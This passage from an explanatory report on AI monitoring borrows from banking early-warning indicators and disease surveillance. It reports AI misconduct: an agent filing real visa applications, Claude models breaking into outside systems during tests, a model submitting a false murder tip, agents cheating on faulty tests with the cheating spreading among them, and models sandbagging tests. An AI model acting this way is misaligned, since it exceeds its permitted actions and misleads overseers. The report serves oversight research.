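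This doesn't invalidate the BIS results, because both BIS studies calculated the trend for each quarter from data up to that quarter. Their scores therefore already reflect the uncertainty at the time, although the studies did choose their thresholds with hindsight. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* (Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) tested two kinds of warning system on 15 emerging economies from 2011 to 2017. The systems did worse when they relied on forecasts of the indicators.

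Like those who track financial indicators, people who track AI may not know at first whether a sharp rise in test scores reflects a lasting acceleration or a single outlier model. Finding out may take several more releases. Banks and regulators could wait a few quarters for better data, but people monitoring AI may not have that long.

### How the gap guides the countercyclical buffer

Regulators use this indicator despite its flaws. Under Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis, they can require banks to build up a countercyclical capital buffer. This is extra shareholders' money that banks accumulate in a boom and may use to absorb losses in a bust. The guidelines suggest starting the buffer when the credit gap reaches 2 and raising it to its maximum when the gap reaches 10.

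National regulators have to take the credit gap into account, but they don't have to follow the formula. Germany shows why that discretion matters. Around 2000 its credit gap was high and no crisis came, but Drehmann argues that its banks were under enough stress to justify a buffer anyway. In 2007 the threat to German banks came mainly from their American and Irish investments, which a measure of German borrowing doesn't cover. Similarly, a government could watch every AI developer in its own country and still suffer an attack that used a foreign open-weight model.

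The buffer also suits an imprecise indicator because it can rise gradually. Aldasoro and colleagues say that small changes in method can shift the best threshold by a few percentage points, so they attach little importance to whether a country is just above or just below it. The Sahm rule has a single threshold, whereas a bank's buffer need barely change when its country's gap rises from 8.9 to 9.1. AI rules could likewise add tests and restrictions in steps, although some decisions, such as whether to release a model's weights, are hard to make gradually.

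### Mehta's version for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) is the most detailed attempt to apply these ideas to AI. "Macroprudential" rules address risks that build up across a whole financial system rather than inside one bank. The paper covers the AI systems that companies use internally for research, testing and production, which are often more powerful than the ones they sell and face fewer rules. The proposal is untested. The paper contains no experiments, and all its thresholds are illustrative.

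Mehta takes six parts of the banking rules and gives each an AI counterpart:

| Banking rules | AI counterpart |
| --- | --- |
| Capital requirements that grow with the risk of a bank's assets | Safety requirements that grow with a model's risk |
| Stricter rules for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system | Stricter rules for the most important AI developers |
| Countercyclical buffer | Controls that tighten when AI capabilities surge |
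| Public disclosure | Published figures on computing power, safety tests and incidents |
| "Living wills" for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model |
| Technical experts at central banks | A government unit that can check companies' claims |

Three scores determine how strict the controls on a model should be. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage the model could do if it misbehaved:

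ECAR = C × A × R

C is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, also from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most widely deployed system.

Mehta works through an imaginary research agent called Model X. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It can use many tools and work for long periods, so A is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it also writes to a system that feeds code into the company's products, so R is 0.15:

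3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

The developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so these scores are uncertain. Mehta therefore uses the top of each plausible range, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach, and gets 6.4 × 10²⁵. This puts Model X in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵. Model X is in that tier only because of the missing information, which gives the developer a reason to disclose more.

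The second score, Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH), measures how thoroughly people have tried to make the model misbehave:

CRTH = sum of (hours × independence × access)

Independence is a weight of up to 1 for testers with no ties to the developer. Access is 1 for testers who can examine the model's internals and 0.2 for those who can only send it questions. Model X has had three groups of testers:

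| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The minimum for the strictest tier is 1,000 weighted hours, so 1,680 hours of testing are not enough.

The third score, the Alignment Robustness Score, measures from 0 to 1 how consistently a model follows its safety rules when people try to trick it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks. Model X refuses harmful requests reliably in simple tests but less reliably during long tasks. It scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75.

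Given these results, the developer would have to isolate Model X from most of the network, block it from writing to the code system until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools. Independent testers would also have to examine it before the restrictions could change.

A fourth measure, the Capability Surge Index, serves the same purpose as the credit-to-GDP gap. It tracks how fast total ECAR is growing across the most important developers, how fast scores on standard agent tests are rising, and whether any model has crossed a danger threshold that its developer set in advance. Officials would have to respond to the index publicly but could decide how far to tighten the rules. A dangerous test result could also trigger tighter controls immediately.

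### Problems with the AI version

A fault in ECAR, which Mehta presents as an advantage, is that it scores autonomy and reach relative to the leading system. If a rival built a far more autonomous agent, Model X's autonomy score might fall from 0.70 to 0.50, which would lower its central ECAR estimate from 3.15 × 10²⁵ to 2.25 × 10²⁵ even though Model X had not changed. If every developer gave its agents more freedom at the same pace, their autonomy scores would stay the same, although the scheme exists to catch this kind of industry-wide build-up. A fixed scale with written descriptions of each level of autonomy would work better.

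ECAR also leaves out what a model is good at. Cutting hacking data, as Moonshot says it did, could make a model safer without changing its computing power, autonomy or reach, so its ECAR would stay the same.

Another difference from the countercyclical buffer is that AI capabilities don't go away when progress slows. A lending boom ends when people repay their loans or default on them, and regulators can then let banks use their buffers. But a model that can break into defended networks is just as dangerous in a year with little progress. Mehta wants controls to relax in calm periods, partly because such rules are more likely to survive changes of government. That may be good politics, but it is safe only if the controls always stay strong enough for existing models.

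Companies would also try to game the scores, as Mehta expects. Model X is 412 weighted hours short of the testing minimum. Each hour of testing by the developer's own team counts as 0.3 weighted hours, so the developer could close the gap with about 1,370 more hours, or three and a half weeks of work by ten employees. Giving the national institute full access to the model's internals would probably reveal more, but would add only 48 weighted hours for the same 80 hours of testing. Mehta suggests discounting tests that repeat earlier ones, which would help, but capping how much in-house testing can count would help more.

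Banks have gamed similar scores for years. Regulators let them use internal models to estimate how risky their assets were, and many chose assumptions that made the assets look safe. The Basel rules limit this with a floor, so a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets can't go below 72.5% of the standard calculation. Mehta proposes similar protections for AI: standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of the company's figure beside the standard one, and outside audits with penalties for false reports.

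Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control people. Some evidence on banks fits this well. Reinhart and colleagues report a study of banks in Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela in which the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets signalled only 7% of problems. Its noise-to-signal ratio was 2.86, which means the signal was more common when nothing was wrong. The difference between a bank's lending and deposit rates did far better, signalling 73% of problems with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.28. The study covers only three countries and doesn't prove that gaming was the cause. But it suggests that the figure at the centre of bank regulation can be a poor warning, and Mehta's main score is modelled on that figure.

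Accountants can check a bank's books because its assets must equal its debts plus its shareholders' capital, and each loan it records is also a debt in somebody else's accounts. Mehta acknowledges that AI capability has no such accounting identity. An auditor can verify how much computing power a company bought, but assessing autonomy takes judgement, and some models can deliberately do badly in tests they recognise. No market constantly reprices the risk of an AI developer, and AI has no equivalent of the central bank, which can lend to everyone in a panic.

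The lack of past cases is harder to fix. The signals approach compares crises with calm periods, but the most severe AI events have not happened yet, so the share of them that an indicator catches can't be calculated. Financial researchers got enough cases by pooling countries, which doesn't help when the event has not happened in any country. Even after a first disaster, monitors might learn less than they would hope. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that each financial crisis differs in its details, and that regulators learned only after 2008 how much the data on bundled subprime mortgages had mattered.

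Mehta acknowledges much of this. The scheme assumes that governments want it, companies comply, the law allows it and gaming doesn't ruin the scores. Mehta concedes that it could give "false assurance" by copying the ratios and tiers of bank regulation without the conditions that make them work. Mehta also worries that governments could misuse the reports, and proposes treating the scores as rough measurements for a pilot to correct.

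One part of the scheme depends less on precise scores. Officials would collect reports from all the main developers and look for problems that appear at more than one company, such as a trick that defeats the safety rules of two companies' models within weeks. For much the same reason, financial regulators watch for banks that hold the same risky assets. A single company can't easily spot such a pattern, and officials can act on it without first agreeing how autonomous a particular model is.

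Mehta would begin with a pilot at one developer and with exercises in which one team attacks and another defends. Officials would time how long it took to assess a report and put a fix in place. These times could show whether the reporting system speeds up a response, but not whether serious danger begins at an ECAR of 5 × 10²⁵.

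## What can disease surveillance teach AI monitoring?

Outbreaks move faster than recessions or banking crises, so health agencies have had to build warning systems that work in days. These agencies also get much more practice. Thai officials assessed 1,435 outbreaks and similar events from the 18 months to June 2025, while American economists have had 15 recessions to learn from since 1929.

### Five ways to watch for disease

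Health agencies run several kinds of surveillance at once, because each misses cases that another can find. The oldest is the notifiable-disease report, which the law requires doctors and laboratories to send to the authorities when they find a listed disease. In Thailand, health workers have three hours to report any of 13 dangerous diseases, such as Ebola and plague, and a week to report 57 others (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*).

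These reports depend on a case definition, the written criteria for what counts as a case. For measles, a patient with a fever and a rash might count as a suspected case, and one with a positive laboratory result as a confirmed case. Doctors can then report suspected cases early without inflating the confirmed count.

AI has the beginnings of a case definition. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a control incident as an AI agent's significant uninstructed action that compromises its operator's limits or oversight. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, gives a likely example. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form online and filed 20 incomplete applications over two separate months. The definition excludes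 cases in which an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving, which keeps the two problems separate. But companies may disagree about which actions are "significant", and if they do, their counts won't be comparable.

Notifiable-disease reports work badly for flu because most people who catch it never see a doctor. Agencies instead recruit sentinel sites, a fixed group of clinics that report every week how many patients they saw and how many had a flu-like illness. Since the clinics count all their patients, the agency gets a rate and not just a total. An AI version, which no government appears to run, would be a panel of hospitals, banks and local councils that reported how much they used AI agents and what went wrong.

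Some health agencies keep sentinel chickens, whose blood they test for viruses that mosquitoes carry. The AI counterpart is a decoy computer that security researchers put online to see who attacks it. In 2024 the nonprofit Palisade Research set up decoys designed to tell AI hackers from ordinary automated attacks. Decoys can show that AI attackers are active, but not how many real victims there are.

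Syndromic surveillance counts symptoms before anyone has a diagnosis. In England, officials count calls to a national health phone line, visits to family doctors and arrivals at emergency departments, and sort them by complaint. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) reports that officials checked more than 12,000 data series every day. A rise in coughs can start an investigation even though it doesn't identify the virus. AI monitoring could similarly track damage, such as a jump in phishing complaints, before anyone knows whether AI caused it. Cybersecurity agencies and companies already collect much of this information, but they usually can't tell which attacks involved AI.

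In event-based surveillance, people or programs scan news and rumours for signs of an outbreak. ProMED, an email service run by infectious-disease specialists, warned its subscribers about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 30 December 2019. Public AI incident databases that collect press reports are an equivalent. They can only contain what reporters hear about, and reporters are unlikely to hear about a model that misbehaves in a company's internal test.

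Wastewater sampling can detect a disease without anyone reporting it. People infected with polio or COVID-19 shed the virus in their stool, often before they feel ill, so laboratories can find it in sewage. One sample can cover thousands of households. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, although doctors had found no paralysed patients.

AI companies have something similar in the logs of what their models do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes searches of such logs after Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. It missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January 2026, and Anthropic noticed the gap only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs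 of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by this scan and found no more cases as severe.

An AI version of wastewater sampling therefore exists, but AI companies run it themselves. Anthropic chose what to search and used its own model to read the results, and no government could have run the search without the company's help. Company logs also leave out open-weight models that people run on their own machines, much as sewage samples leave out houses with septic tanks.

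### How a daily count produces a signal

With 12,000 series to check, officials need a rule that picks out the unusual ones. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), which needs little past data because it compares today's count with counts from a recent week. It has three basic versions, C1, C2 and C3.

Suppose a hospital counts patients who arrive with a fever and a cough. On nine ordinary days it sees 8, 12, 10, 8, 12, 8, 12, 8 and 12. Over any seven consecutive days of these nine, the average is 10 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 2. A mild outbreak then brings 14, 15 and 15 patients on days 10, 11 and 12.

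C1 measures how far today's count is above the average of the previous seven days:

C1 = (today's count − average) ÷ standard deviation

On day 10, C1 is (14 − 10) ÷ 2 = 2.0, which is below the threshold of 3, so there is no signal. By day 12, the previous seven days include two days of the outbreak, so a count of 15 looks more normal and C1 falls to 1.3.

C2 uses the same formula but leaves a gap of two days between today and the seven-day baseline. On day 12 its baseline is still days 3 to 9, so the outbreak hasn't affected it. C3 combines the last three values of C2. It subtracts 1 from each, ignores any negative results and adds up the rest. On day 11, when day 9 contributes nothing:

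C3 = (2.0 − 1) + (2.5 − 1) = 2.5

The threshold for C3 is 2, so this is a signal.

A cumulative sum, or cusum, keeps a running total of how far the counts exceed a reference level. Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2008), in *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks*, give this form:

new total = old total + today's count − reference level

If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero. To detect a rise from 10 patients a day to 14, the hospital might choose a reference level of 12, halfway between them, and a threshold of 6.

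| Day | Patients | C1 (threshold 3) | C2 (threshold 3) | C3 (threshold 2) | Cumulative sum (threshold 6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 14 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 11 | 15 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.5, signal | 5 |
| 12 | 15 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 4.0, signal | 8, signal |

No single day was extreme enough to trigger C1 or C2. C3 and the cumulative sum detected the outbreak because they add up moderate increases over several days.

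If the hospital went on seeing 15 patients a day, EARS would soon treat 15 as normal, because its whole baseline would be outbreak days. The cumulative sum would keep rising, because its reference level is fixed. As people use AI agents more and more, an AI monitor that compares misuse counts with a fixed level would eventually signal all the time, while one with a moving baseline could miss a steady rise in real danger. England's daily system, which Noufaily and colleagues tested, partly solves a similar problem by adjusting the expected count when fewer clinics send in data. An AI monitor could make the same kind of adjustment if it had data on how much people use each model.

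### How many outbreaks the rules catch

Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2009), in *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model*, measured how much accuracy these rules lose when officials demand fewer false alarms. They added 64 simulated outbreaks, averaging eight cases each, to real data from Western Australia, where doctors had reported 31 hepatitis A cases in 150 days. They set each method's threshold to give a false alarm on about 5% of ordinary days, and again at about 1%.

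| Method | Outbreaks caught, 5% false alarms | Average days to catch them | Outbreaks caught, 1% false alarms | Average days to catch them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EARS C3 | 96.9% | 3.0 | 26.6% | 4.3 |
| Cumulative sum, 14-day baseline | 96.9% | 3.9 | 75.0% | 5.6 |
| Hidden Markov model, 14-day baseline | 100% | 5.0 | 93.8% | 7.3 |

C3 caught 62 of the 64 outbreaks at the looser setting but only 17 at the stricter one. The hidden Markov model, which estimates the probability that an area has switched from an ordinary state to an outbreak, still caught 60 at the stricter setting, but it took longer. It also had more information than the other methods, because only it included cases in neighbouring postcodes. An AI monitor might benefit similarly from recording which incidents involved the same model or customer.

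Outbreaks are harder to detect in real hospital data. In *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) added 310 kinds of simulated outbreak to counts from emergency departments around Seattle. At a rate of one alert per 100 days, the three versions of EARS detected between 34% and 39% of outbreaks. The best method, which adjusted for the season and the day of the week, detected 54%. All six methods were poor at detecting outbreaks that built up slowly and did best with large, sudden surges, which a doctor would probably notice anyway.

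Outbreaks were much easier to detect when the usual count was low. The best method caught 85% of outbreaks when the hospitals normally saw two patients a day with the complaint, and 28% when they normally saw 60. A monitor would therefore have a better chance of detecting misuse in a narrow category, such as requests for help with one particular pathogen, than in all misuse combined. But narrower categories mean more series to track, and so more false alarms. If a government tracked 40 kinds of misuse across 50 AI models, it would have 2,000 series, and a daily false alarm rate of 1% per series would produce about 20 false alarms a day.

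England's health officials already face this problem on a larger scale. In simulations by Noufaily and colleagues, the method England used for daily data gave a false alarm on about 4.7% of ordinary days. Across 12,000 series, that would be more than 500 false alarms a day. Officials therefore treat a signal as a reason to look more closely, and they act on only some of the signals they review.

Even deciding which signals are false takes judgement. In a 2008 study, Watkins and colleagues asked two experienced epidemiologists to mark the outbreaks of mosquito-borne Ross River virus in nearly 14 years of Australian data. The two agreed on most, but one also wanted to include two periods of unusually high infection, in 1992 and 1994. They settled on 15 outbreaks after a discussion. Experts on AI incidents would probably disagree more often, since they have less experience and no laboratory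 test to draw on.

### What went wrong with Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used Americans' searches to estimate how many of them had flu. The CDC's figures, from sentinel clinics, took one to two weeks to appear, while Google's were about a day old. Google's engineers had compared 50 million common searches with the CDC's past figures and kept the 45 that matched best.

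Google Flu Trends first failed seriously in the spring of 2009, when it badly underestimated the first wave of swine flu. Google had built the model on data from ordinary winter flu, and this wave came out of season. Google then revised the model, but the new version overestimated flu, reaching about double the CDC's figures in the winter of 2012–13. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google stopped publishing them in 2015.

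Part of the trouble was that Google tried 50 million candidate searches, so some would match any winter pattern by chance. The engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which is also a winter activity. Michaillat's 95,832 recession indicators carried the same risk of chance matches. News coverage probably also led healthy people to search for flu symptoms. And Google kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, so searches could rise when the number of sick people had not.

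AI usage data would have all these weaknesses. A count of questions about dangerous viruses could jump after a film about a pandemic, or fall because a company had redesigned its app. Lazer and colleagues found that a simple projection of the CDC's old figures beat Google's estimates, but combining the two did better than either. This is another reason to keep fast AI indicators and pair them with slower ones.

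### The four questions of the International Health Regulations

A local outbreak can become a global problem, so governments have agreed on when they must tell the World Health Organization (WHO). The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, contain a decision instrument for this purpose. A few diseases are always notifiable, including smallpox and any new type of human flu. For other events, officials ask four questions:

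- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment, even if it doesn't know the cause. WHO then decides separately whether to declare an international emergency.

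This design suits AI better than the credit gap or the Sahm rule in one respect, because nobody needs a long record of past disasters to set the threshold. Officials can answer its questions about a kind of event they have never seen. The question about spread would have to change, though. A risk of spread separates a dangerous virus from a local case of food poisoning, but all copies of an AI model are identical, so almost any misbehaviour by a popular model could recur elsewhere. Nearly every odd action would then get two yeses, for being unexpected and for being able to spread. Asking whether the developer can still fix or withdraw the model would be more useful.

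In both fields, honest reporting can hurt the party that reports. Governments have a reason to keep an outbreak quiet because they fear the trade restrictions covered by the fourth question. An AI company that reports an incident risks lawsuits and lost customers.

### The 7-1-7 target

Health agencies can also measure how fast they work. Under the 7-1-7 target, which Frieden and colleagues proposed in 2021, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible health authority within one day of detecting it, and complete the early response within another seven days. The early response consists of seven actions, including sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory and informing the public.

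*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Watakulsin and colleagues later did the same in Thailand.

| Share of events that met the target | Five countries, 41 events | Thailand, 1,435 events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection within 7 days | 54% | 85% |
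| Notification within 1 day | 71% | 73% |
| Early response within 7 days | 49% | 83% |
| All three | 27% | 50% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because officials in the five countries picked events that represented their main risks, while the Thai study included every recorded infectious-disease event with usable dates. Both columns also leave out outbreaks that nobody detected, so the true record is somewhat worse.

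Strict rules seem to speed up notification and response more than detection. For Thailand's most dangerous diseases, officials met the notification target in 95% of events and the response target in 99%, but the detection target in only 71%. In the five countries, the most common obstacle to detection was that health workers didn't suspect the disease. One outbreak of a vaccine-preventable disease went undetected for 157 days.

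### The false tip in Philadelphia

We can time an AI incident in the same way. On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description in one case. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions banned creating accounts and entering personal data, among other things, but didn't ban submitting forms.

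Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Detection took 72 days against a target of seven, and notification took nine days against a target of one. The police department called the delay "unacceptable". The harm was small because the police website had marked the tip as spam and homicide detectives never saw it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact, and that the company briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

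The health definitions need changes to fit a case like this. Under 7-1-7, the detection date is when any system first records the event. The police website recorded the tip on the night it arrived, so on a literal reading detection took no time and notification took 81 days. Computers record almost everything, which makes "first recorded" nearly meaningless for AI. The detection date should instead be when someone recognises that a model has done something wrong.

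Who receives the notification also matters. A health ministry must be notified and is also the authority that acts. In Philadelphia, the police were the victims and had no power over Anthropic's tests. An AI monitoring system would need separate clocks for telling the people affected and telling a regulator. The response clock also needs its own list of actions, perhaps such as stopping the task that caused the problem, searching the logs for similar cases and correcting the instructions.

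Seven days may be the wrong target for AI, because it reflects how quickly diseases spread and how long laboratories take, while an AI agent could submit thousands of forms in an afternoon. Still, Anthropic took more than two months to find the tip and at least six months to find the January break-in, so even seven days would be a large improvement. A government could start measuring these delays now, even with only a handful of incidents and no theory of how dangerous AI might become.

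### Do AI agents infect one another?

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes failures among groups of AI agents as an epidemic. One agent breaks a rule by chance, others read its work and copy it, and some later return to normal without becoming immune. If this is right, monitors could use methods from epidemiology, such as finding and isolating the first case.

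The best test so far is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which ran 17 experiments on AI agents that write software. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway. In many experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code.

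When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% after three rounds.

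So far, the spread of cheating looks a lot like an infection, and some agents seemed resistant. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. The results also suggest that catching a cheat isn't enough to stop it spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the rejected work in the shared record, and 34% of the agents that then saw it also cheated. A hospital would have a similar problem if it diagnosed a patient with measles but left them in the waiting room. Removing the rejected work might help, though Vaid hasn't tested that.

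Other results fit an infection badly. In one experiment, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced this to a statement in the instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone read that statement, 30 out of 68 cheated. This is closer to food poisoning at a wedding, where guests fall ill because they ate the same dish. Investigators need to find the dish, because isolating the first sick guest wouldn't protect the others. In the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second programming problem, so exposure to a cheat doesn't always spread it.

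The comparison with infection is weakest for dangerous capabilities. A virus has to travel from person to person, so officials who detect the first ten cases have some time to act before there are ten thousand. When a developer publishes the weights of a model that can break into company networks, anyone with suitable hardware can have that capability the same day, so officials can't isolate the first cases or measure a growth rate.

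A contaminated batch of food, sold in hundreds of shops at once, is a better comparison for a dangerous AI model. Investigators look for a food that the victims have in common, trace it to the factory and recall the product. If people use a model through its developer's own servers, a recall can be faster than a food recall, because the developer can change or withdraw the model for everyone at once. The developer can't recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so a useful warning would have to come from tests before its release.

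## Which AI measurements give advance notice, and which only confirm?

The table lists nine measurements, including tests before release, that could warn of a dangerous AI capability or confirm that it has arrived. They are in rough causal order, from the chips that developers buy to the damage that victims suffer. Which ones give advance notice depends on the event, which here is criminals without expert skills routinely using AI to break into company networks.

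| Indicator | What it measures | Who holds the data | How early it moves | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and training compute | Computing power available for training models | Chip makers, cloud companies, developers | Perhaps a year or more before | Better methods need less compute, and compute doesn't reveal what a model is good at |
| Internal capability tests | What unreleased models can do | Developers and the testers they invite | Weeks or months before release | Developers choose the tests and what to publish |
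| AI's share of AI research | How much of the work of building AI models AI does | Developers | Before the capabilities that it speeds up | Activity can grow faster than progress |
| Public test results | What models can do in standard tests | Government institutes and independent testers | Around release, often months before open-weight models catch up | Tests become too easy, models recognise them, or testers use a weak set-up |
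| Cost per successful task | The price of one success, including failed attempts | Testers, and developers' price lists | After the first success, before routine use | Prices change, and attackers have other costs |
| Open-weight lag | Months between a closed model and an equally capable open-weight one | Testers | About 4 to 7 months before open-weight models catch up | The next lag may differ from the last |
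| Adoption of agent tools | How many people and firms use AI agents, and for what | Developers, cloud companies, business surveys | Before or alongside misuse | Most users are harmless |
| Observed misuse | Attempts that somebody detects | Developers, security firms, police | Early cases come before routine use | Counts depend on how hard people look |
| Harm | Money lost, services stopped, people hurt | Victims, insurers, police | Afterwards | Victims often can't tell whether AI was involved |

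The timings are rough and would depend on the event. For example, a single attack with a biological weapon might come with no earlier misuse to count.

### What developers learn first

Data on chips give the earliest notice because a developer has to buy or rent chips and run them for weeks or months before it has a new model. The research group Epoch AI keeps public databases of chip sales and AI data centres, which a government could build on. But these data are a crude guide to any particular danger. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK's AI Security Institute thinks that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. More compute is therefore a reason to expect models that are better at hacking, but it doesn't show how much better they will be or when they will arrive.

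Internal tests are much more specific. Under its safety policy, OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. While its Astra model was still unreleased, OpenAI announced that early results were too strong to rule out that level, and it tightened its security and tested its safeguards more heavily. Acting before there is proof makes false alarms more likely, but it gives more time.

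Outsiders usually learn about gains in AI capabilities later than people with early access to the models. On 23 September 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, recorded its belief that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) published this on 9 November, the day Anthropic released the model, so outsiders learned of it 47 days after people with early access.

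AI's share of AI research could move even earlier, because AI that speeds up research brings forward every later capability, but it is the hardest of the nine to measure. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments with AI agents. It warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with those gains, since research has many other bottlenecks. OpenAI's November report of the same name also tracks spending on agents relative to staff costs, how researchers divide their time, and an overall index of model capability.

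Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. A single percentage for "research done by AI" would hide that difference.

An experiment can do better than counts of code. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. METR assigned them at random to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight:

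8 ÷ 4.4 = 1.8 times as fast

This pilot used a single task, so 1.8 isn't an estimate for research in general. But a government could pay to repeat the experiment with each new model, and the result wouldn't depend on how a company counts lines of code.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI development. The company can meet it by observing such a speed-up or by expecting one. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

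Officials can likewise warn a town of flooding when forecasters expect heavy rain, or when the river passes a mark on the bridge. The forecast is a leading trigger and will sometimes be wrong. The mark is more reliable, but some streets may already be under water by the time the river reaches it. Delay is especially harmful when monitoring AI research, because a real speed-up in research also shortens the time left to respond.

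METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drawing on internal data that Anthropic has largely redacted, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times and quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz also points out that public models alone could show one large jump and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration is clearer when unreleased models are included.

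The warning may have been possible months earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's filing came 118 days after 15 July.

Outsiders can't check a trigger based on what a company expects, and a company selling shares may have reasons to sound either confident or cautious. Weather forecasters deal with a similar problem by publishing forecasts that people can score later. If Anthropic said how large a speed-up it expected, by what date and on which measure, a government could eventually work out how often such warnings were right.

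### METR's time horizons

The best-known public indicator of AI capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do, so the time horizon is not the length of time the model itself works.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the standard method. METR first pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

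chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If h is 27 hours and b is 1, the model would complete a third of 54-hour tasks and four fifths of tasks that take a person a little under seven hours.

A model with a 50% average success rate can have very different success rates on individual tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. A model could therefore be completely reliable at one dangerous task even if its average looked unimpressive.

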